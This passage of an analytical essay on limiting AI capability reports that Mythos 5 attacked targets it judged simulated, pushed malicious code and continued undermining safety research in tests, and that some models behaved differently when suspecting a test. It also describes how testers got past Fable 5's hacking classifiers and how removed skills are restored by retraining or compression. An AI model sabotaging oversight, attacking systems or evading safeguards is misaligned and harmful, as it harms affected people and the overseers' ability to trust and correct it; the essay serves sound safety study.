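AISI then replayed the scenario in simulations and published the results in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned more often that they might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

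Anthropic got a similar result when it replayed one of the break-ins from its own cybersecurity tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world.

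Newer models misbehaved less at one company but more at OpenAI. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models.

The most informative comparison may be one that AISI ran before the release of Opus 5. Each model took over partway through a task in which an AI agent was already undermining safety research, and AISI counted how often the model actively continued. The results appear in Anthropic's system card:

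| Model | Continued undermining the research |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.1% (2 of 1,482 samples) |

Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 on many tests of ability and ahead on some, but Opus 5 continued the sabotage about a hundred times less often. Something other than general capability must explain most of that gap. Without the last row, the table would look like decent evidence that misbehaviour rises with capability.

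Training is the obvious candidate, since Anthropic changes much more than capability from one model to the next. For the same reason, neither Anthropic's audit nor AISI's investigation can settle whether capability matters. The newer Claude models in AISI's replay also suspected more often that they were being tested. Opus 5 voiced this suspicion less than the other models in Anthropic's audit, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Suspicion could bias the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or it might attack because it thinks nobody real will get hurt. For similar reasons, thezvi objects to Anthropic's description of Opus 5 as its most aligned model. He argues that anyone can be sure only that it has the highest scores on the automated tests.

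To isolate the effect of capability, a developer would need a family of models that differ in as little else as possible. It could train one design at several sizes, or save copies at several points in pretraining, and then give every version the same alignment training. It would test them all in the same scenarios, preferably ones the models couldn't distinguish from real work. It would repeat the process a few times, because a single training run might produce an unusually good or bad model.

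The researchers would have to count attempts separately from successes. A weak model might leave a stray password unused only because it never found it, so some scenarios should point the password out. If stronger versions still made more attempts, that would be good evidence that less capable models do less harm. The Qwen3 comparison in *The Hot Mess of AI* is fairly close to this design, but it measured mistakes rather than unsanctioned attacks.

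A weaker model that misbehaved just as often could still do less damage, since it might try the same supply-chain attack as Mythos 5 and fail. Anthropic relies on this reasoning in its products. When its filters flag certain requests to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The combined system scores slightly worse on some alignment tests because Opus 4.8 is a little more willing to do things it shouldn't. Anthropic argues that the arrangement can still be safer because Opus 4.8 can't help as much. The tests can't confirm this, because at such low scores they mostly measure a model's willingness, not how useful its help would be.

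### Misuse

A model adds to the danger from criminals only if they can do something with it that they couldn't do otherwise. Researchers call this extra ability *uplift*. For a particular attack it can be written as

uplift = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success without it)

A model that knows no more than a search engine gives little extra help to anyone planning an attack, and even an excellent model gives little to an expert who could already carry one out. The main concern is people who can do most of what an attack requires but lack something the model can supply.

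Difficult attacks have many steps, and the attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose there are ten, each with the same independent chance of success, and the attacker gets one try. This table gives the chance of completing the attack:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A limit that reduces the chance of success at each step of a multi-step attack from 90% to 70% prevents most of the attacks that would have succeeded. The same twenty-point drop from 50% to 30% prevents almost none, because nearly all the attacks would have failed anyway. Real attackers can retry a step, which would raise all these numbers, but an attack's overall chance of success would still change sharply over some ranges of per-step success and barely change over others.

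Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons treat more capable models as more dangerous. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the handful of world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

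Anthropic also treats Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model than Opus 5, as having crossed CB-1. A general cap set just below Opus 5 would therefore do nothing about the danger that CB-1 describes, however much other ability it removed. To remove that danger, the cap would have to be below Sonnet 4.6.

Nobody knows exactly where these thresholds are. Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed CB-1, and it describes its treatment of these models as conservative. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

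The threshold also depends on who is using the model. Anthropic judged Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 in biology partly because Opus 5 wasted time checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. thezvi was unconvinced, arguing that a smart user wouldn't let the model waste eight hours of a 24-hour study and could compensate for both faults with better instructions. If he is right, some limits may stop only careless users.

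Attackers have different skills and so need different amounts of help from a model. Each attacker may have a sharp threshold of model capability above which an attack becomes possible, but across all attackers, harm from misuse would rise more gradually with capability. A cap on capability could therefore be worth having if it stopped many people from carrying out an attack, even if some still could.

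### Harms that need little capability

Plenty of misuse needs no expertise. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes how people already use AI to generate material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make intimate images of people without their consent. These harms are well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Existing systems are already more than good enough to make fake images that fool or humiliate someone, so a cap on future models would come too late. A cap on a language model's skill at science or programming wouldn't affect image generators.

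False reassurance is another example of harm that takes little capability. If a person describes chest pain to a chatbot and it replies that this is probably just stress, the reply could kill them, and any model that can write a fluent sentence could produce it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a less dramatic case, a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A less capable model would probably know less medicine and law, so a cap on capability might make this sort of harm more common.

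Training seems to matter more here than general ability. thezvi reports Anthropic's results on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which graders judged Opus 5's responses appropriate 69% of the time, compared with 58% for Fable and 54% for Mythos. Opus 5 is close to the other two in general ability, so its higher score is unlikely to come from being weaker. thezvi doesn't think a perfect score would be desirable, because in some cases he trusts the model over the graders' guidelines.

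The table assumes that a limit lowers a model's general ability and leaves its alignment training and safeguards alone.

| Type of harm | Effect of lower capability | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the same job | Increases | The most capable agents broke the fewest rules in customer-service tests |
| Errors on jobs that people give only to strong models | Reduces | People would not hand over the job, or would check the work more |
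| Number of attempted misaligned acts | Unknown | No comparison has separated capability from training |
| Damage from each misaligned act | Reduces | A weaker model is more likely to fail at what it attempts |
| Misuse that needs expert skill | Reduces if the limit is below the threshold, otherwise leaves | Attackers need help with particular steps |
| Scams and faked images | Leaves | Existing systems are already good enough |
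| False reassurance and bad advice | Leaves or increases | It takes little ability, and a weaker model knows less |

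## Removing particular skills from a model

Skill removal is meant to prevent misuse that requires expertise, without reducing a model's abilities broadly as a general capability cap would. A developer can keep the relevant text out of pretraining, train a finished model to forget it, or concentrate the knowledge in particular parts of the model and delete those parts. Researchers usually test these methods on harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Many use WMDP-Bio, a public four-option multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology that is not dangerous in itself. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%.

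### Filtering the training data

In data filtering, the developer flags documents on the unwanted subject, removes them from the pretraining collection and trains a model on the rest. These collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so flagging each one has to take little compute.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter. They had a language model extract keywords, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects. The first stage kept any document with fewer than two keywords, which was about 92% of the collection. A small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

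They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), including one on unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keywords flagged. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. When the filtered models had to judge each answer to a WMDP-Bio question separately, they did no better than chance. When the answers were shown together, they still did worse than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered the score further.

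Filtering had a much bigger advantage when the researchers tried to teach the biology back by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biology at all.

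O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of retraining is not many. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can afford that can probably afford more. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and material on real weapons would take rarer expertise.

Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on propensities. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be abusive without any particular knowledge, whereas helping with a weapon takes precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. If they are right, filtering is suited to limiting capabilities but is a poor substitute for alignment training.

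Their filter also flagged more harmless documents than relevant ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

Removing a skill by filtering out training documents is difficult partly because a single document often mixes subjects. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases in English documents. To remove all the French by dropping documents, OpenAI would have had to discard a lot of English. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving the related subject of biology, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In the most thorough version, they replaced each medical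 token with a blank marker and left the surrounding text unchanged.

The researchers measured the effect by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. An ordinary model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the medical loss of their largest token-filtered model. When they removed whole documents instead, an ordinary model needed about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology and was not noticeably worse in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, although frontier models are far larger than any of these.

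A model may need to know a subject to recognise questions it should refuse, so filtering could make its refusals less reliable. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

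### Unlearning

A developer has to decide on filtering before pretraining, which is usually too late for a model that already exists. Unlearning starts from the finished model and two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. In its general form, the developer trains the model to minimise

−*L*(forget) + α × *L*(retain)

where *L* is the loss on each collection and α sets how much weight to put on preserving everything else. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the loss on the unwanted material up while holding the other loss down. What comes out is a model of the same size and design with slightly different parameters.

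A leading method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), applies the same idea to the model's internal signals. It minimises

‖φ(forget) − *cu*‖² + α‖φ(retain) − φ₀(retain)‖²

Here φ is the list of numbers the model computes partway through processing a token, and φ₀ is the list the original model would have computed. The direction *u* is random, and *c* is a fixed size. Unwanted text therefore produces numbers close to noise, while other text produces nearly the same numbers as before.

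Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared nine unlearning methods on three open-weight models. They then gave each usable model 250 million tokens of ordinary training in following instructions, after taking out the life-science material. These are some of the results for biology on Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters:

| Method | WMDP-Bio | General knowledge | School mathematics | WMDP-Bio after ordinary training |
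|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.2% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| Gradient ascent (no retain term) | 25.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | Not compared, because the model had collapsed |
| Gradient difference (the general form above) | 81.0% | 81.2% | 74.7% | 82.2% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 82.4% | 84.7% | 78.3% |

Gradient ascent removed the biology knowledge by destroying the model's abilities in general. Gradient difference kept most of the model's abilities but also nearly all of the biology knowledge. RMU looks far better than either before further training, but the last column shows that ordinary training restored about seven eighths of the knowledge it had removed, even though the training wasn't meant to restore it.

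Someone trying to reverse unlearning needs very little data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite research in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples was enough. The usual explanation is that unlearning suppresses a model's use of its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so a small change to the parameters can make it available again.

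Filtering outlasts unlearning by different amounts in different experiments. Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens to bring a model treated with RMU back to the level of an untreated one, and 85 million for a model trained on filtered documents. Rathi and Radford found that token removal took 13 times as many tokens to reverse as RMU, but document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. So it would be unwise to treat the tenfold advantage over circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance* as a general rule.

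Unlearning is more useful on a model that stays on a company's servers, where users usually can't alter the parameters. Even there it isn't reliable. Shilov and colleagues cite cases in which people recovered suppressed knowledge just by rephrasing a question.

### Knowledge localisation

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted documents, because any that the filter misses teach the model as usual. Knowledge localisation copes better with these misses. Before pretraining, the developer reserves a small share of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject. In Shilov and colleagues' version, training then follows these rules:

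- When the text is clearly about the unwanted subject, only the reserved parameters change.
- When the text is clearly about something else, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- When the label is missing or doubtful, the whole model trains normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes whatever they have learned.

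Shilov and colleagues first tried this on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the unwanted subject and deliberately left some of it unlabelled. In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of that amount. Once the reserved parameters had started to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those parameters too. Less Spanish leaked into the other parameters as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

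They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general performance, this model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, even when a strict filter had also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localisation slowed general learning by about 6%. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, the same as for the strict filter.

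These models are very small, and Spanish and encyclopaedia biology are very different from weapons knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also measured loss rather than scores on a test like WMDP, because their models were too weak to score meaningfully on one. Their results justify trying the method on larger models, but not relying on it yet.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) has since tested a similar method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers added small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and let each module specialise in its own subject during pretraining. The developer can switch each module on or off separately, so four modules give 16 versions of the model. A virology laboratory, for example, could get the virology module without the cybersecurity one. Data filtering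 requires a separate training run for each version. The researchers compared five versions, so their method needed a fifth as much training as filtering.

Each model's score compares it with an ordinary model. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With complete labels, the modular models closely matched filtered ones. When half the labels were missing, the modular model scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, and the filtered model scored 0.85.

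A score of 0.60 may understate how much was removed, because a small model gets better at predicting virology papers largely by getting better at English, which no method should remove. In a test on children's stories, even filtering with complete labels left a score of 0.65 on one removed topic. Scores on removed subjects fell as models grew, probably because larger models gain more from subject-specific knowledge.

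Nobody knows whether the separation would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, and Roland and colleagues haven't tested the method at frontier scale. They warn that it would complicate training in ways developers may not welcome.

### Removable experts

Localisation also has to begin before pretraining, but REX, a method from Jin and colleagues, starts from a finished model. It uses the mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts and a router that picks a few of them to process each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

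The procedure has four steps:

1. Count how often each expert handles hazardous text and how often it handles general text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals. The copies are the removable experts.
2. Train on both kinds of text. Among the experts, hazardous text changes only the removable ones. General text changes only the originals, and the removable ones are off. Meanwhile, train the router to send hazardous tokens to the removable experts.
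3. Delete the removable experts and use a light dose of RMU to clean up what remains.
4. Put the removable experts back, train the whole model to follow instructions, and delete them again to make the public version.

A single run of instruction training produces a full version for authorised users and a restricted one for everyone else. On Qwen3.5, the full version scored 81.7% on WMDP-Bio and the restricted version scored 42.8%. The original model scored 84.0% after the same training.

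There is good evidence that the removable experts contain the biology knowledge. Before instruction training, adding them back to the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, with nothing else in the model changed. On another model, Intern-S2, deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts had almost no effect.

But deleting the experts is not enough by itself. It left Qwen3.5 at 62.9%, and the RMU clean-up then lowered that to 32.4%. RMU alone, with the same settings, lowered the original model to 41.6%.

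The main advantage of REX is supposed to be that its removal lasts. This table gives WMDP-Bio scores for all three models:

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, before further training | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| REX, after training with the removable experts attached | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| REX, after training without them | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
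| Separately tuned RMU, after the same training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the scores after further training with the removable experts attached, which are much better than RMU's. The experts absorb most of what the model relearns during that training, and the developer then deletes them. Someone who downloads the restricted model doesn't have those experts, so the scores after training without them are a better guide to what would happen after release. Those scores are still lower than RMU's, but the model recovers a good deal of the biology. All this training used ordinary instruction data. *Deep Ignorance* ran a harder test by retraining its models on the unwanted subject itself.

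With both REX and Roland and colleagues' modules, the developer may still have a version with the dangerous skill. Someone could steal that version, or an insider could misuse it. If it turned out to be misaligned, the restrictions on the public version would not help. If a model never leaves the developer's servers, switching a module off is similar to changing a permission, because the developer can switch it back on at any time.

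### Overlap with useful knowledge

All four methods require someone to distinguish the dangerous knowledge from the rest. Knowledge for making vaccines overlaps with knowledge for making biological weapons, and Roland and colleagues accept that where the overlap is large, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method.

REX shows that removing hazardous biology from a model can also weaken its general knowledge of biology and health. Ten subjects in these fields make up 15% of the questions in MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Jin and colleagues used, but they accounted for between 57% and 75% of the fall in its scores after the removal. The restricted version of Intern-S2 scored 68.2% in these subjects, compared with 85.8% after the same RMU treatment without the deletion. A medical student would notice the difference, but an average score across all subjects would mostly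 hide it.

Hacking skills are harder than weapons biology to remove without losing useful abilities, because finding a weakness in a program takes much the same understanding as repairing it. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of an ability that is very valuable to legitimate users and also useful in attacks. Anthropic faced this trade-off in 2026, when it chose to leave out cyber training. A developer could still sell a model without weapons biology to most of its customers, but far fewer would buy one that couldn't program.

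Offering separate versions to authorised users reduces this drawback, but the developer then has to judge who is asking and why, which skill removal was supposed to avoid.

### Supplying the missing facts

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another model and tested models on them with and without a passage containing the answer. Filtered models did well when given the passage. Shilov and colleagues expect the same result with localisation.

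This matters more now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, the model adds little, because a person could find it without the model. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a novice might not understand a technical paper, and a model that keeps its general knowledge of biology might be able to explain it. Filtering is probably more useful for information that is hard to find or scattered across many sources.

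Circuit breaking helped by interfering with the model's ability to use hazardous text, even when that text was in its prompt. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either did alone, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with facts supplied in the prompt.

A company that runs its own model can also restrict what the model searches. O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage because the company could train one filtered model and connect it to a specialist database only for users it trusts.

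### Proving that a skill is gone

A low test score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, which is a problem for any argument that relies on a model's inability. The score may also be hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP-Bio, nearly twice what guessing would be expected to score. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but many published results use the original test.

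Retraining is a tougher test, because it can reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't show. Its result depends on how hard the testers try. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only 512 passages per subject, and they expect retraining on much more material to partly restore the removed skills, even in a filtered model. A developer can truthfully say that a skill didn't come back after a certain amount of retraining, but not that it never will.

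Removal can also fail after testing. People often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, for example by storing each parameter in four bits. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing unlearning methods fail under this compression. A regulator could therefore certify the uncompressed model while people use a compressed version that still has the skill. Testing the compressed versions as well is a sensible precaution.

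The biggest limitation of these experiments is how much they differ from the danger they are meant to represent. WMDP-Bio tests whether a model knows facts, not whether it could guide someone through months of laboratory work. Most of the models that researchers trained from scratch were also far too weak to give that kind of help, even before any skills were removed. Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they lacked the resources to train a model large enough to have dangerous abilities.

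### The International AI Safety Report's verdict

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio and colleagues call data filtering effective against some undesired capabilities. It seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. The obstacles they list include the cost of checking enormous datasets, filtering mistakes, the many languages on the internet, and texts whose harmfulness depends on context. They repeat the finding that filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as defences added later, but warn that it may also damage useful abilities.

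They are less confident about unlearning. They think it can make models substantially safer, though it also prevents some good uses, and that so far it has been "challenging to do robustly". They also think it is still hard to evaluate how well any of these safeguards would withstand a real attack.

Developers have started using some of these methods anyway. Bengio and colleagues mention OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which the company released with open weights in August 2025. OpenAI reported that even versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This result is more relevant to real decisions than an experiment with Spanish stories, though it is the company's account of its own product.

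The modular models and REX, which appeared later in 2026, partly address these concerns. The modular models tolerate missing labels, and REX works on existing models. Neither has yet shown that a skill stays out of a frontier model when a capable attacker tries to restore it. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed more robust removal of unwanted capabilities as a research goal.

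## Hacking skills withheld from Claude models in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic tried to sell models that were excellent at programming but weaker at hacking. This is the clearest real trial of a capability limit so far, partly because the company also had a stronger line of models, Claude Mythos, and gave both lines the same tests. It later sold a Mythos model to the public with classifiers to block hacking, so readers can compare withholding a skill with blocking its use.

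### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

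This restricted who could use Mythos Preview but did not limit its capabilities. The model could still hack, and anyone who stole its parameters would have had all of its ability.

The restriction also gave Anthropic time to develop safeguards. The company chose to try them first on its next Opus model because that model would do less damage if they failed.

### Three limited Opus models

Opus 4.7 came out a week later. Anthropic wrote that during training it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. It didn't explain the method or report any results in the announcement. Opus 4.7 was the first model with the new safeguards, which detected and blocked requests that suggested high-risk hacking.

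Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 on 24 July. It states in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided training" both models on cyber tasks. The models presumably still learned a good deal about computer security from pretraining, since Anthropic described leaving out tasks rather than filtering text.

Anthropic published the results of several hacking tests in the Opus 5 system card. The company ran them with safeguards off, so they measure capability:

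| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

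An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and then develop an exploit for it. Even Mythos 5 completed an exploit on fewer than 2% of the roughly 830 targets. ExploitBench and the Firefox test start from known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Firefox. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a long operation against a simulated organisation.

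(Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 gives Opus 4.8's success rate on OSS-Fuzz as 61.5%. That is probably the failure rate. R&D World reported that Opus 4.8 failed to score on 61.5% of the targets, which matches the 38.5% in the table.)

Opus 5 was almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Among attempts in the Firefox test that got at least partway, Mythos 5 produced full exploits in 221 of 225 (98%), Opus 5 in 131 of 218 (60%), and Opus 4.8 in about 13%.

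The gap was smaller on ExploitBench, where Opus 5 produced three quarters as many full exploits as Mythos 5. A lower success rate also matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts at a Firefox exploit with Opus 5 would succeed about 89% of the time, slightly more often than a single attempt with Mythos 5. Real attempts are not independent, because some flaws are probably beyond Opus 5 however often it tries. The Firefox test also leaves out some of the browser's defences, so an exploit that succeeds in the test would not yet work on somebody's computer.

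The limit made no detectable difference in AISI's tests, in which a model attacks a simulated company network. On one network, an early version of Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts, and an early version of Mythos 5 had done so in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and AISI judged them similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once inside. On a second network, which had some basic defences, neither model finished, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it. Nobody was defending either network, so the tests didn't measure how the models would do against a company whose staff noticed the attack and responded.

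### Why exploitation lagged

Epoch AI, a research group, warns against conflating finding vulnerabilities with exploiting them. The two skills overlap with ordinary programming to different degrees.

A developer that rewards a model for repairing software is also training it to find vulnerabilities, because both tasks draw on the same understanding of code. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 5 found the root cause of a bug in a popular open-source program and fixed a case that the community's patch had missed. The same careful reading would help it find a security flaw.

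Ordinary programming tasks provide little practice at exploitation. A programmer who finds a bug normally fixes it, while an attacker has to use it to make the program do something specific, often despite several layers of defence, and one wrong step can ruin the attempt. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

It also helps explain why Opus 5 did so well on AISI's networks. These contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and a persistent agent can make a lot of progress by noticing such weaknesses and keeping track of what it has learned. Developers deliberately train these abilities into coding agents. The Decoder reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, but it averaged 4.4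 points to Mythos Preview's 9.9 on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full exploit.

### How much of the gap the limit caused

The missing training may not explain the whole gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and thezvi gives it only part of the credit. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strong coding and reasoning, not to special training in hacking. If the same is true of Mythos 5, it may be better at exploits because it is a more capable model, and Opus 5 might have lagged even without a limit.

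Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability, so the large gap between them in exploitation suggests a more specific cause. To test this, Anthropic would need to train a second Opus 5 that differed only in having been trained on cyber tasks, and it has not published such a comparison.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is easier to interpret, because Anthropic withheld cyber training from both. In eight weeks, the number of full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on the Firefox test. Anthropic says this improvement came from the model becoming more generally capable. Withholding the training may have kept Opus 5 below Mythos 5, but Opus 5 was still far better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

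### Fable 5 and its classifiers

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this strong (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Fable 5's safeguards against hacking work in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal signals in every conversation. If it flags something suspicious, a separate language model reviews the conversation and helps decide whether to block it. When a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees which model replied. Businesses that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, labeled with the category of reason, but they can choose to have another model answer.

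When Anthropic ran Fable 5's classifiers on ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The company concluded that Fable 5 gives a would-be hacker almost nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already offers. This is slightly overstated, because the classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, and Fable 5, the stronger model, was working on it until then.

To test its models' safeguards against attackers who disguise what they want, Anthropic built an automated attacker that could rephrase its requests, split a task into pieces and start again when it was blocked. With the models' normal safeguards on, it completed 73% of a set of hacking tasks using Opus 4.7, 57% using Opus 4.8 and 5% using Fable 5. In a public competition against similar safeguards, people made about 100,000 attempts and found two ways around them, each of which worked for only one task.

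AISI had more success. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps in a row, but not reliably to complete a whole operation. Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them whenever someone published a general way around them.

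Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models. The classifiers screen for work such as setting up pretraining or designing specialised AI chips, and are not supposed to affect most AI research. Anthropic says it added the restriction because Fable 5 might speed up rival developers who have weaker safeguards. It has a commercial interest in the restriction too, since its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

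The company changed this restriction two days after launch. In the revised version, flagged requests go to an Opus model and app users are told, as they are when a hacking request is flagged. The company acknowledges in the system card's changelog that the original version was different in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards. Users who don't know that a weaker model answered may rely on worse work when they could have discounted the answer or gone elsewhere.

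### What the restrictions cost defenders

Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to the weaker model, across all restricted subjects. Security engineers would probably see the switch more often, because their work often involves what the classifiers look for. Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model* lists the rerouting among users' frustrations with Fable.

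Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, mostly because it chose to allow more. Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, because people who have the source code are usually trying to fix it. Its classifiers still block looking for vulnerabilities in finished programs, exploit development, and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems.

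This is a sensible limit, but it also blocks some defensive work. A hospital that buys software usually gets only the finished program, so its security staff can't check it for flaws in the way that Opus 5 allows. Defenders also use exploits. A team with a thousand reported flaws has to decide which to repair first, and trying to exploit a flaw is one way to tell whether it is dangerous.

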